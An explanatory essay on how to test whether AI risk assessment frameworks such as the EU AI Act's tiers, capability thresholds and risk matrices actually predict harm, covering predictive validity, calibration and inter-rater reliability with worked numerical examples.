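# How to tell whether an AI risk assessment framework predicts anything

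## What AI risk frameworks are and what evidence could support them

An AI risk assessment framework is a written method for identifying, classifying or scoring the harm that an AI system, an AI model or its developer might cause. Governments, standards bodies, researchers and AI companies publish such frameworks. The assessor is the person, team or language model that applies a framework to a case, and the rating is the result, which may be a tier, a score, a threshold verdict or a probability. Regulators and companies use ratings to decide which systems need extra testing or human oversight and which may go on sale. Many of those decisions assume, perhaps wrongly, that a system with a worse rating is more likely to do harm. Psychiatry, finance and engineering have spent decades working out how to check the same assumption about their own risk tools.

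Suppose a software company sells employers a tool that writes job descriptions. A recruiter enters a list of tasks and a few required qualifications. The tool drafts the text and proposes further qualifications, which the recruiter can keep or delete. The company asks two assessors which tier the tool belongs in under the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that ties legal duties to levels of risk. Both consult the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Under the draft, a generator that works only from qualifications a human recruiter has chosen performs a "narrow procedural task" and is not high-risk, but one that produces the necessary qualifications itself is. One assessor rates the tool exempt because a human starts the list and approves it. The other rates it high-risk because applicants will face requirements that software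 wrote.

The company adopts the lower tier because the exemption depends on the provider's own assessment. A national authority might later rule on which assessor read the law correctly, but the ruling would not show whether tools of this sort keep qualified people out of jobs more often than other exempt tools do. In this example, nobody collects the data needed to find out.

Real classifications have the same problem. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026), from the appliedAI Institute for Europe, reports that reviewers used a language model to help sort 628 German AI start-ups into the Act's tiers, but could not settle the tier of 69. It says that software that plans work shifts may be low-risk if it relies on predicted customer numbers and high-risk if it relies on employees' characteristics. It also warns that separate oversight bodies could reach conflicting interpretations. There is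 little to check yet, because the high-risk rules for uses such as hiring apply only from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline of October 2026.

### What the frameworks give out

Frameworks differ most, for the purpose of testing, in what they hand to the person who uses them.

**Lists of risks.** The MIT AI Risk Repository is a database of more than 1,700 risks from 65 frameworks. An assessor can use it to avoid overlooking a type of harm, but its entries only describe possible harms and don't rate any particular system.

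**Management processes.** The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 set out how an organisation should manage risk. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), an organisation using NIST's framework should specify why it is developing a system, who the stakeholders are and which features of the setting will matter. An auditor can confirm that a company followed the steps, but the company may still have misjudged the risk.

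The AI Act sorts AI systems and practices into legal tiers. It bans some practices, imposes detailed requirements on high-risk systems, requires openness about others (a chatbot's users must know that they are dealing with AI) and leaves the rest largely alone. For the listed uses, the European Commission treats a system's intended purpose as the only test of whether it is high-risk, before any exemptions are considered. A program for ranking job applicants is therefore in the same tier whether it was tested carefully or carelessly. This means the tier might distinguish dangerous uses from harmless ones, but it can't show which products are better within the same use.

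**Numerical scores.** Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a questionnaire for government departments that plan to automate decisions. The answers are worth points, and the total places the system at one of four impact levels.

**Capability thresholds.** Frontier safety frameworks are AI developers' published policies on catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets "High" and "Critical" capability levels in areas such as biology and cybersecurity and requires safeguards for each level. A finding that a model has crossed a threshold describes what the model can do, but doesn't predict how often people will be harmed as a result.

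**Quantitative risk models** give probabilities. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025, cited by Ziosi and colleagues) took probabilistic risk assessment, which is used in industries such as nuclear power, and adapted it to AI. The analyst traces the chains of events that could lead from a hazard to a harm and estimates how likely each chain is.

Of these outputs, only a probability is an explicit forecast of how often harm should occur. Tiers and scores imply that higher-ranked cases should go wrong more often, or more badly, than lower-ranked ones. A list or a process makes no forecast about a given system, but researchers could still test whether organisations that follow the process have fewer incidents than similar organisations that do not.

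The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. But Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, found no specific method for calculating this risk in any official document, from the Commission's original impact assessment to its recent guidelines. They also interpret the Act's risk tiers as partly the result of lawmakers weighing possible harm to people's rights against a system's legitimate purposes and the burden of regulation. A tier can therefore be both a forecast and a policy choice, and evidence about outcomes can test only the forecast.

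### The terms of a test

Suppose an assessor rates 200 hiring tools before employers start using them. A year later, researchers find that 20 of the tools wrongly screened out qualified applicants. That finding is the outcome, meaning the harm or recorded sign of harm used to check the ratings.

*Inter-rater reliability* is how consistently independent assessors give the same case the same rating. Measuring it would require a second assessor to rate the same 200 tools without seeing the first set of ratings. Some ratings would match by chance, so researchers usually subtract the agreement expected from chance alone. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) contains a small exercise of this kind, in which four raters independently sorted the AI Act's 87 requirements for high-risk systems into three classes. They agreed fairly well, but they were sorting legal requirements, so assessors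 might not agree as well when rating AI systems.

*Predictive validity* is how well ratings made beforehand match the outcomes that follow. The ratings must come first because an assessor who has already read about a scandal can easily rate the tool behind it as dangerous. The choice of outcome also matters. For example, the appliedAI Institute placed about 25% of the start-ups it could classify in the high-risk tier, whereas the Commission had expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to fall there. This comparison is useful for budgeting, but both figures are shares rated or expected to be rated high-risk, and neither measures harm.

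Predictive validity has two parts, and ratings can have one without the other. *Discrimination* is how well the ratings rank the cases that led to harm above the cases that did not. It can be measured by how often a randomly chosen tool from the 20 harmful ones has a worse rating than a randomly chosen tool from the other 180. *Calibration* is whether stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about one in ten tools with a 10% forecast goes wrong. An assessor who gave every harmful tool a 2% chance of harm and every harmless tool 1% would discriminate perfectly but be badly calibrated. If the assessor gave all 200 tools a 10% chance instead, the forecasts would be well calibrated but would not discriminate at all. A tier such as "high-risk" can't be tested for calibration until someone attaches a rate to it.

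The *base rate* is the share of all cases in which the outcome occurs, here 20 in 200, or 10%. Impressive figures mean little without it, because someone who declared every tool harmless would be right 90% of the time and still miss all 20 cases of harm.

A *baseline* is a simple rival prediction that the framework must beat. One baseline could be to expect trouble from any tool whose maker had complaints the year before, and another could be to rank the tools by the number of applicants they process. If a rule that takes a minute to apply predicts as well as an assessment that takes a team several weeks, prediction is a poor reason to do the assessment, though it may still have other uses.

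*External validation* means testing a framework on cases that were not used to build it, preferably with testers who did not help build it. Designers adjust questions and cut-off points until a framework fits the examples they have, and some of that fit is accidental. AI adds another difficulty because the systems change so fast. Ziosi and colleagues point out that existing AI risk standards mainly address narrow systems, which perform one kind of task, and were largely written before general-purpose models arrived. A framework with an excellent record on résumé screeners would still need a new test before anyone relied on it for a model that can also write software and run a company's email.

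### Approval, adoption and coverage

Publishers of frameworks usually offer other credentials. On its website, for instance, the MIT project quotes users' praise for a "rigorous, comprehensive taxonomy", reports that 272 international experts ranked AI risks by severity, and says its resources are used across government, industry and academia. These credentials are reasonable for a reference database, which should be complete and convenient, but it would be a mistake to accept them for a framework meant to tell dangerous systems from safe ones.

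Expert approval deserves the most respect of the three. People who know a field can spot a missing hazard, a muddled question or an absurd threshold, and for a harm that has never happened, their judgement may be most of the available evidence. But approval is an opinion about the framework, and experts who have read the same literature can miss the same problems. Calling a method rigorous also makes no prediction that later events could contradict. An expert who puts the chance of a particular harm within twelve months at 10% has made a forecast that others can score against what happens.

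Wide adoption shows that a framework is practical, cheap, or compulsory. Every company that sells a hiring tool in the EU will have to deal with the AI Act's tiers, whether or not the tiers track harm. But adoption also produces many ratings that researchers could later compare with outcomes.

Coverage is how many topics, principles or stages of development a framework addresses. It matters because an assessor is unlikely to rate a harm that the framework leaves out. It is also the easiest property to compare, because doing so only requires reading the frameworks. *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 frameworks, nine of them from government bodies, by the ethical principles they address, the people they involve, the stages of a system's life they cover and the kind of assessment they prescribe. That comparison helps an organisation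 choose a framework, but the researchers wrote that it was "unclear how effective these frameworks are" at assessing and reducing risk. Broader coverage would not settle this, because a framework that flagged every possible harm for every system would have perfect coverage but would not distinguish one system from another.

### Why the order matters

The sensible order is to test agreement first, then prediction, then the decision, because a failure at one stage limits what the next stage can achieve.

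Suppose each "high-risk" rating of the 200 hiring tools counts as a prediction of harm and each "exempt" rating as a prediction of no harm. If two assessors disagree about 80 tools, exactly one of them is right about each of those 80. Their average accuracy therefore cannot exceed 80%, even if both are right about the other 120, and an employer who sees only one rating cannot tell whether it is the correct one. Prediction is still possible when assessors disagree. Several assessors' pooled rating can be steadier than any single rating, but then people should test the pooled rating and use it in practice.

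However, assessors can agree perfectly and still predict nothing, as they would if they rated hiring tools by the first letter of the product's name. The European Commission wrote its draft guidelines partly to bring about "uniform application" of the high-risk rules, and more worked examples may well lead assessors to choose the same tier more often. That would make the ratings more reliable, but it would not show that tools in the higher tier are more harmful.

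Even when the wording is clear, assessors may disagree because some have a financial stake in the result. A lower tier means fewer duties, and studies behind the Commission's 2021 impact assessment, which the appliedAI Institute for Europe quotes, put the first-year cost of compliance at €216,000 to €319,000 for a firm of 50 people with one product. If companies control the method or its application, they could adjust what they measure until the system lands in a cheaper tier, which Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking". Two assessors employed by the same company might then agree closely, which is one reason to test agreement between assessors who have no stake in the result.

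The last step matters because of the same costs. If, without the rules, high-risk hiring tools would have harmed no more applicants than exempt ones, companies are spending that money in the wrong place, and applicants who face a harmful exempt tool go without protection.

Not every rule needs this kind of support. A legislature may decide that people are entitled to know when they are talking to a machine, and that can be a good law even if no forecast of harm comes true. The exemption in the opening case does need support, because it rests on a claim about how exempt tools behave. The European Commission says that a tool which meets one of the listed conditions typically does not materially influence decisions, and so does not lead to a significant risk of harm. A record of what happens to the people who apply through exempt tools could prove this wrong.

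## How to turn a risk rating into a prediction that can fail

A record of harm can show that a rating was wrong only if someone specified beforehand what would count against it. The label "high risk" is too vague. If a hiring tool with that label causes no trouble for a year, the assessor can reply that the danger was real and the employer was lucky. The assessor can also defend a low rating after the tool causes a scandal, since the rating didn't rule one out.

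The assessor, or a researcher who uses the ratings, has to settle seven questions that the rating leaves open to rule out both replies. The example is a set of hiring tools, each rated high or low risk before employers start using it.

1. Name the unit. A rating might describe a model, a product built on the model, or one employer's use of the product. Here the unit is one product, counted once however many employers use it.
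2. Define the outcome. "Harm to applicants" is too loose, because people will argue about it after every complaint. Here a serious incident is a fault that wrongly screens out at least 50 qualified applicants.
3. Decide who records it. Gasiola and colleagues warn that companies which estimate risk only from observed harms have a reason to collect little data, since no recorded harm gives an estimate of zero. Here outside auditors check a sample of rejected applications from every tool. They must look equally hard at both groups, or they will find more incidents wherever they look harder.
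4. Fix the time window. A tool with a one-in-a-million chance of wronging each applicant looks very safe, but if it handles a million applicants a year, it has about a 63% chance of wronging at least one of them. Here the window is the first twelve months, and a tool withdrawn after three months counts as a quarter of a year in use.
5. Choose the comparison group. Here it is the hiring tools rated low in the same year. A comparison with spam filters would mostly show whether hiring is a riskier business than filtering email.
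6. State the expected difference or rate. "More incidents" is a weak claim, because a difference of 1% would satisfy it. Here the claim is a factor of three. Avalanche services, which rate regions on a five-level danger scale, offer a precedent. In Switzerland, skiers' observed risk rose about fourfold from the first level to the second and about fourfold again to the third, according to research cited by Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*.
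7. Name the baseline. Here it is a ranking of the tools by how many applicants they process.

A "high risk" rating becomes a prediction that can fail when the assessor states that, in their first year, systems rated high will have at least three times as many recorded serious incidents per year in use as systems rated low. The assessor should date and publish this prediction before anyone knows the results. The prediction should also specify whether the high-rated systems will carry extra safeguards, since effective safeguards would shrink the difference.

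Suppose 60 tools rated high spend a total of 50 years in use and have 15 serious incidents, or 0.30 per year of use. The 140 tools rated low spend a total of 125 years in use and have 10 incidents, or 0.08 per year. The ratio is 3.75, so the prediction came true. But with so few incidents, the underlying ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.7 to 8.4. The result is decent evidence that the high-rated tools have a higher incident rate, but not that the rate is three times as high.

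The baseline might still predict incidents better than the framework. Suppose the 60 busiest tools also spent a total of 50 years in use and had 18 of the 25 incidents, which leaves 7 for the rest. Their incident rate would be more than six times that of the other tools, so counting applicants would have separated the tools better than the assessor did.

### What each kind of framework implies

**A list of risks** implies that few incidents will fall outside it. To test this, researchers could agree that the list fails if more than 5% of next year's incidents fit none of its categories, then sort those incidents. The categories have to be narrow, because any incident would fit in one called "other social harms". Gaps in a list matter most when someone adds up its risks to get a total. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts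 and concludes that many current methods may give only a lower bound on risk, because they model a fraction of the possible scenarios.

A tier implies an ordering, but the label rarely shows how much riskier each tier is than the one below it. The avalanche scale's designers intend danger to multiply from level to level. Ebert and colleagues asked 19 professional forecasters in Scotland how many of 100 steep slopes would avalanche at each level if a person crossed them. The average answers were about 3, 17, 42, 64 and 82, so the estimated danger increased almost sixfold between the first two levels but only 1.3-fold between the last two. These forecasters issue the ratings professionally and still misread the differences between levels, so a company reading "high-risk" in a statute is unlikely to know what ratio the lawmakers had in mind.

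**A capability threshold** implies that models below it add little risk. To make that testable, a developer has to specify how much risk counts as little, and compared with what. For example, it might claim that novices using a model below its biology threshold will have a success rate on a test task at most five percentage points higher than novices using a search engine. Jackson and colleagues point out that threshold decisions may need cautious, upper-bound estimates, whereas rough or lower-bound estimates can be enough for choosing between safeguards. A method might therefore be good enough to pick the better of two safeguards but not to declare a model safe.

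A probability implies a frequency if the assessor says what it is a probability of. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) defines its likelihood levels by odds, with each level covering a factor of ten, such as 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Outsiders can catch mistakes in numbers like these. The paper gives rolling a double six three times in a row as an example of the 1-in-1,000 to 1-in-100 level, but the odds of that are 1 in 46,656, which belongs two levels lower.

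### Words that nobody can check

Assessors often write "likely" or "rare" when they should give a number. Ebert and colleagues also asked the 19 forecasters how many slopes in 100 would avalanche if triggering was "likely". The answers ranged from 8 to 64, and ten forecasters said 50 or fewer. Suppose an assessor calls a serious incident "likely" for each of 100 AI systems, and 30 of them have one. The assessor greatly underestimated the risk if "likely" meant 8 in 100 and greatly overestimated it if it meant 64, but nobody can tell which from the rating alone.

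The low answers weren't necessarily careless, because people tend to read "likely" as a smaller number when an event is rare and severe. A one-in-ten chance of an avalanche, for example, is alarming to someone about to cross the slope. Many of the AI harms that worry assessors most are also rare and severe.

Official definitions of probability words are of limited help, partly because they differ. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* reports that "likely" means 66–90% at the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and 60–90% at NATO. In US intelligence reports it means 55–80%. Readers also ignore the definitions. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies and found that the average reading of "rare" ranged from 7% to 21%. On European drug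 labels, "rare" means 0.01% to 0.1%, so even the lowest average was 70 times the official maximum.

Putting the numerical range next to a probability word helps readers understand it as intended. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had meant. With words alone, the readers' ranges overlapped the official ones by 32% on average. A link to a table of definitions raised the overlap only to 39%, and fewer than half of the readers given the link clicked it. With the numbers in brackets after each word, the overlap was 66%. A framework that defines "likely" in an appendix should therefore repeat the range wherever the word appears.

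The problem remains when a language model is the assessor. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) had 19 models convert eleven expressions, such as "possible", into numbers. The models put the expressions in the same order as people do but generally gave higher figures. "Possible" averaged about 51%, against about 37% for people. If a company replaced its human assessors with a model, its forecasts could change even though the wording stayed the same.

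### Why risk matrices can rank hazards backwards

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. The assessor picks a row and a column, and the colour of the cell where they meet gives the rating. Companies also score AI risks on likelihood and impact, and *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) argues that these scores rest heavily on subjective judgement.

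*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows mathematically that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. They can also give a smaller risk the higher rating. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats one of Cox's examples, which uses a matrix from a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the top frequency category, but an ounce counts as negligible, so the first leak is rated medium and the second high. Yet the first leak loses 840 ounces (52.5 pounds) a week, more than five times as much as the second. An assessor who judges a chatbot's bad advice one conversation at a time could underrate the total harm in the same way.

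Reversals are worst in the familiar case where severe harms are rare and mild ones are common. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) sets out Cox's argument with a grid of four cells. Likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, with the line between low and high at 0.5. Suppose they add up to 0.75 for every hazard.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Severity | Grid rating | Expected loss (likelihood × severity) |
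|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 | 0.40 | Low | 0.14 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.60 | Medium | 0.09 |

Hazard B gets the worse rating but has the smaller expected loss. Expected loss is always above 0.125 in the low cell and always below it in the medium cells, so the grid ranks every such pair in the wrong order and does worse than random guessing.

Better colouring reduces the errors but cannot remove them. Hazards with the same expected loss lie along a curve that slopes down across the grid, and that curve has to cut through the straight-sided cells. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a post on the blog Eight to Late, explains Cox's minimum requirement, that everything in the top category be a greater risk than everything in the bottom one. An assessor with a well-built grid can therefore safely claim only that red cases will do more harm than green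 ones, since a yellow case could do more harm than a red one or less than a green one.

How much damage this does in practice is less clear. Vatanpour and colleagues tried a larger grid on Canadian data for 12 infections that blood transfusions can spread, where the severe infections were indeed the rare ones. The grid correctly ranked the medium risks above the low ones, although "low" covered a thousandfold range of expected loss. Reversals appeared only when they added hypothetical hazards generated from the pattern in the data. Their conclusion that grids should inform decisions but not drive them seems fair.

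Multiplying risk scores does not turn them into a testable prediction. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a developer that multiplies scores for likelihood, severity and observability to rate each hazard from 1 to 64, but does not make clear how it sets those three scores. Krisper objects to this kind of arithmetic because ranks show only order, so a likelihood score of 4 need not mean twice the likelihood of a 2. Including observability also gives an easily detected hazard a lower score than a hard-to-detect one that happens just as often and hurts just as many people.

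Murphy and Matthews would replace overall guesses with 64 observable factors, such as whether anyone has tested the system for bias. That may help assessors agree, but someone still has to check whether the factors correlate with more incidents. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) goes further with a method for weather forecasting. Forecasters give a probability for each level of severity, the matrix turns those probabilities into a warning, and a scoring formula rewards accurate probabilities.

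### The objection that frameworks are not meant to predict

Many people who use frameworks would object that prediction isn't the point. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, values the matrix for promoting discussion, which he considers "sometimes more useful than the actual rating". Guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence presents it as a screening tool for deciding which issues to treat first. Lawyers have a deeper objection, and Gasiola and colleagues cite scholars who doubt that anyone can measure harm to a fundamental right without contradiction. The AI Act bans police from using live biometric identification in public places, with some exceptions. Gasiola and colleagues read the ban as based on how serious the intrusion is, so a low rate of incidents would not show that the ban was a mistake.

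The objection holds for rules of that kind, and also when a framework makes a named manager responsible for a system or gives rejected applicants a right to an explanation.

It fails when the reason for a rule is a belief about how systems behave, such as the belief that a higher tier needs stricter duties because its systems are more dangerous. That belief can be false even if the framework has other purposes. Under the AI Act, before the European Commission adds a use to the high-risk list, it must find that the use is at least as risky as those already listed. Gasiola and colleagues answer the charge of contradiction by noting that courts already weigh how seriously a measure interferes with a right. One EU court awarded a man €400 because the Commission had unlawfully transferred his personal data abroad.

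Gasiola and colleagues also argue that the Act puts severity before probability. A defender of the tiers could then accept that high-risk systems go wrong no more often than others, but argue that they do more harm when they do. This is a reasonable prediction, and researchers could test it by counting the people harmed in each incident, or by having judges grade the severity of each incident without knowing the system's tier.

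*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), which scores the ways AI benchmarks can mislead, acknowledges that assessors' likelihood scores are not likelihoods in the statistical sense. The scores therefore don't have to pass a calibration test, but anyone who uses them to decide what to fix first still assumes that problems with higher scores occur more often.

Even the modest claim that a framework organises attention is partly factual. In two randomised online experiments with 2,699 participants, *How People Understand Risk Matrices* found that grids were not always better than plain text at presenting risks. A company could run a similar trial in its own review meetings, giving half the teams a grid and the other half a plain list of hazards. It could then count how many of the faults discovered later each group had put near the top.

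## How to test whether different assessors give the same rating

The prediction that hiring tools rated high-risk will have three times as many incidents means little if a tool's rating depends on who assessed it. Researchers can check for this before any harm occurs, simply by having several people rate the same case files separately. Yet few do, even in fields with decades of experience. *Reliability Gaps Between Groups in COMPAS Dataset* (Räz, 2024) cites a survey of US tools for predicting reoffending in which only two of 53 studies reported inter-rater reliability.

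### Setting up the test

The researcher prepares one file for each system, containing what an assessor would normally see, such as the intended purpose, the technical documentation and any test results. Every assessor gets the same files and instructions and rates each system alone. The assessors don't discuss a case until all the ratings are in, because after a discussion the researcher can no longer tell how each assessor would have rated it independently.

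The assessors should resemble the people who will use the framework, and they shouldn't all come from the same office. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* had four raters sort the AI Act's requirements into classes, and it notes that agreement among people with the same professional background measures consistency, not whether they read the law correctly.

The choice of cases also affects how often assessors agree. A researcher who picks only spam filters and facial recognition systems for identifying protesters will probably find excellent agreement, because most people put these at opposite ends of the scale. The cases should reflect the mix that assessors see in ordinary work, plus some extra borderline ones, and the researcher should report the borderline results separately.

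Some months later, the assessors should rate some of the same files again, mixed in with new ones, because people who can't reproduce their own ratings are unlikely to match a colleague's.

This design probably overstates agreement in ordinary use, where assessors often gather their own evidence. Two people who interview the same developer may learn different facts, and giving them identical files removes that source of disagreement. Having them interview the developer separately would be a fuller test, but it would cost more. Räz suspects expense is already why so few people test reoffending tools, although rating one person with COMPAS, one of the best-known tools, takes only 10 to 60 minutes.

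### Subtracting the agreement that chance would produce

Imagine that two assessors rate the same 100 AI systems as high or low risk.

| | Assessor B: high | Assessor B: low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor A: high | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Assessor A: low | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The two assessors agree on 80 of the 100 systems, so observed agreement is 0.80. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Each assessor rates 30% of the systems high. If both assigned ratings at random in those proportions, they would both choose "high" for 0.30 × 0.30 = 9% of systems and both choose "low" for 0.70 × 0.70 = 49%, so chance agreement is 0.58.

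Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the assessors achieved:

kappa = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Even with 100 systems, the underlying kappa here could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.34 to 0.71. With ten systems in the same proportions, the plausible range would be from just below 0 to 1.

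Kappa drops when one rating is rare. If two assessors rated 100 systems, and both rated two high and 88 low, while each alone rated five of the other ten high, they would agree on 90% of systems. But chance agreement would be 0.87, and kappa only 0.23. Räz describes this as a known problem, because kappa can understate reliability, and uses an adjusted version (twice the observed agreement, minus 1) that would give 0.80. Which figure is fairer depends on the use. A regulator who cares mostly about the high tier might prefer 0.23, since the assessors agreed on only two of the 12 systems that either rated high.

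The choice between kappa and its adjusted version can reverse a conclusion. Räz simulated assessors' mistakes in data from COMPAS, with the same amount of error for everyone. The predictions were mostly less reliable for white people when measured by kappa, but mostly less reliable for everyone else when measured by the adjusted version. Researchers should therefore publish the full table of ratings so that readers can calculate either figure.

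The full table also shows whether one assessor is stricter. Suppose A had chosen "high" and B "low" in all 20 disagreements in the first example. A would then have rated 40 systems high and B only 20, yet kappa would have risen slightly, to 0.55.

### Tiers, scores and larger groups

Plain kappa counts every disagreement equally, which makes little sense for ordered tiers. Weighted kappa penalizes larger disagreements more. In the common quadratic version, the penalty grows with the square of the distance between the ratings, so a three-tier disagreement gets nine times the penalty of a one-tier disagreement.

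Krippendorff's alpha suits studies with more than two assessors, or where some assessors skip cases. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. In *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*, Hanif, Constantino Torres and colleagues (2024) report Krippendorff's guidance that values above 0.8 are satisfactory and values from 0.67 to 0.8 support only tentative conclusions.

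For numerical scores, such as the points in Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between systems rather than differences between assessors and other error. One version measures consistency and ignores a constant gap between assessors. If assessor A always gives ten points more than assessor B, their consistency is perfect, but A will put some systems in a higher impact level than B does. Tests of a framework that converts scores into levels therefore need the version that measures absolute agreement.

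### How disagreement hides a link with harm

A rating depends partly on the system and partly on the accident of who assessed it. The accidental part has no connection with later harm, so it spreads the ratings out without making them follow the outcomes any more closely. Mistakes in the record of harm have the same effect. Together they shrink the correlation that a researcher can observe:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of outcomes)

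Reliability here is the share of variation in a measure that is not error, and the intraclass correlation estimates this share. Suppose the true correlation between ratings and outcomes is 0.50, and reliability is 0.60 for the ratings and 0.80 for the outcome records. The researcher will observe a correlation of about 0.50 × √(0.60 × 0.80) = 0.35. The ratings then account for 12% of the variation in outcomes instead of 25%.

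A weak result can therefore mean that the framework measures the wrong things or that it measures the right things badly, and a reliability test helps to show which. Poor measurement is still a fault in the framework, because an employer who relies on the ratings gets the errors too. The formula is valid only if the errors are random and unrelated. If the person who rated a tool dangerous also decides which complaints about it count as harm, the observed correlation could be too high.

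*Why Inter-Rater Reliability Matters for Recidivism Risk Assessment*, a brief from the US Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance, describes how the researchers Duwe and Rocque compared hand-scored and automated versions of a Minnesota tool for predicting reoffending. They measured each version's AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender scores higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. Where the intraclass correlation between scorers was 0.60 to 0.74, the AUC was 0.05 lower for hand scoring. They estimated that this difference would mean more than 1,000 extra errors a year among roughly 8,000 people released from prison.

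One remedy is to replace questions of judgement with questions of fact. Duwe and Rocque suggest checking whether a prisoner has had visitors instead of asking whether the prisoner is a "social isolate". Another is to average the ratings of several independent assessors. If one assessor's ratings have reliability r, the average of k assessors' ratings has reliability kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r). If r is 0.60, averaging two assessors' ratings would raise reliability to 0.75, and averaging four would raise it to 0.86. Averaging reduces only random error, so it won't correct a misconception that all the assessors share.

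### What tests of AI frameworks have found

Hanif and colleagues directly tested the tiers in a draft of the AI Act by asking 16 people who work in AI-related fields to classify eight AI systems. Four systems came from the draft, and four were cases that earlier authors had found difficult. Each participant classified four of the eight with the legal text alone, then the remaining four with a decision tree that the researchers had designed.

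| Krippendorff's alpha | Text alone | With decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious cases | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Difficult cases | 0.23 | 0.09 |

All four figures are far below 0.67. The tree raised accuracy on the obvious cases from 66% to 72%, but agreement on the difficult ones fell almost to chance level. One difficult case was a system that measures a truck driver's fatigue and plays a sound to keep the driver going for longer. Some participants thought it should be banned because it distorts behaviour, and others placed it in the high-risk tier because they thought it would benefit drivers and employers. The drop in agreement may be accidental, because each case had only eight ratings per condition. Everyone also used the tree second, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results. It would still be unwise to assume that a decision tree makes hard cases easier.

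A larger study of the final law provides less evidence about agreement. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, had 78 practitioners at one large company classify AI systems with a web-based questionnaire. They observed 11 and logged the clicks of the other 67. Twenty-one of those 67 reported trouble with particular questions, nine of them with the question about whether other EU product laws require an outside assessment. In the observed group, only half of those who answered a follow-up survey felt confident classifying a system alone.

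Schnitzer and colleagues describe misclassifications, for instance by people who considered how someone might misuse a system instead of what it was for. But they don't report how often these happened or give any figure for accuracy or agreement. They couldn't measure agreement because each participant classified a system of their own. A company that repeated the exercise could measure it by asking a second employee to classify each system.

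Agreement was better in a study that rated compliance rather than risk. In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems. They instructed it to make about a third of them comply with the AI Act and the rest violate it in some way. Three legal experts from a team of six scored each excerpt from 1 to 5 for how likely the system was to comply with a given article. Krippendorff's alpha for their scores was 0.651.

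People describe a figure like this very differently. Marino and colleagues call their alpha moderate and too low for strong conclusions. On a widely used scale for kappa, 0.65 counts as "substantial", and by a rule of thumb for the intraclass correlation it counts as "good". Duwe and Rocque, having seen how much prediction suffered, would call any intraclass correlation below 0.75 poor. These are different statistics, but the adjectives are a poor guide to whether a rating is good enough to use.

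Much of the disagreement came from two of the six experts, one who scored well below the others on average and one who scored well above. Without these two, alpha would have been 0.786. Marino and colleagues were right to keep them in, because a company can't choose its regulator after seeing the verdict. Averages can also hide alarming cases, such as one credit-scoring system that its three experts scored 1, 5 and 5. Real documentation might produce less agreement, since companies don't write files to be deliberately compliant or deficient.

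The third kind of evidence concerns outcomes. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read reports of ten AI incidents. Their weighted kappa was 0.56 for the AI Act risk level and 0.31 for the severity of harm. The reviewers scored ten types of harm per incident, so the severity figure is based on 100 ratings, but these cover only ten incidents.

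If a larger study confirmed the kappa of 0.31, it would be a serious obstacle to testing any framework. Quadratic weighted kappa behaves much like an intraclass correlation, so it can be used as the reliability in the formula above. Even perfect risk ratings would then correlate at only √0.31 = 0.56 with one reviewer's severity scores. Researchers who want to test ratings against severity should have several people score each incident, or count something simpler, such as the number of people hurt.

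Agreement seems to depend on how much judgement a question requires. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, the four raters agreed most about which requirements concern documents (multi-rater kappa 0.73) and least about which address AI-specific risks. In *Classifying AI Systems*, Aiken (2021) tested four simple frameworks on 361 members of the US public, who made 1,831 classifications. Aiken counted a system characteristic as consistently classified if at least 65% of people gave the same answer, and the best framework achieved this for only about half of the characteristics. A summary table helped, and so did labels that describe what a system does, such as "decision" and "action", instead of "medium" and "high".

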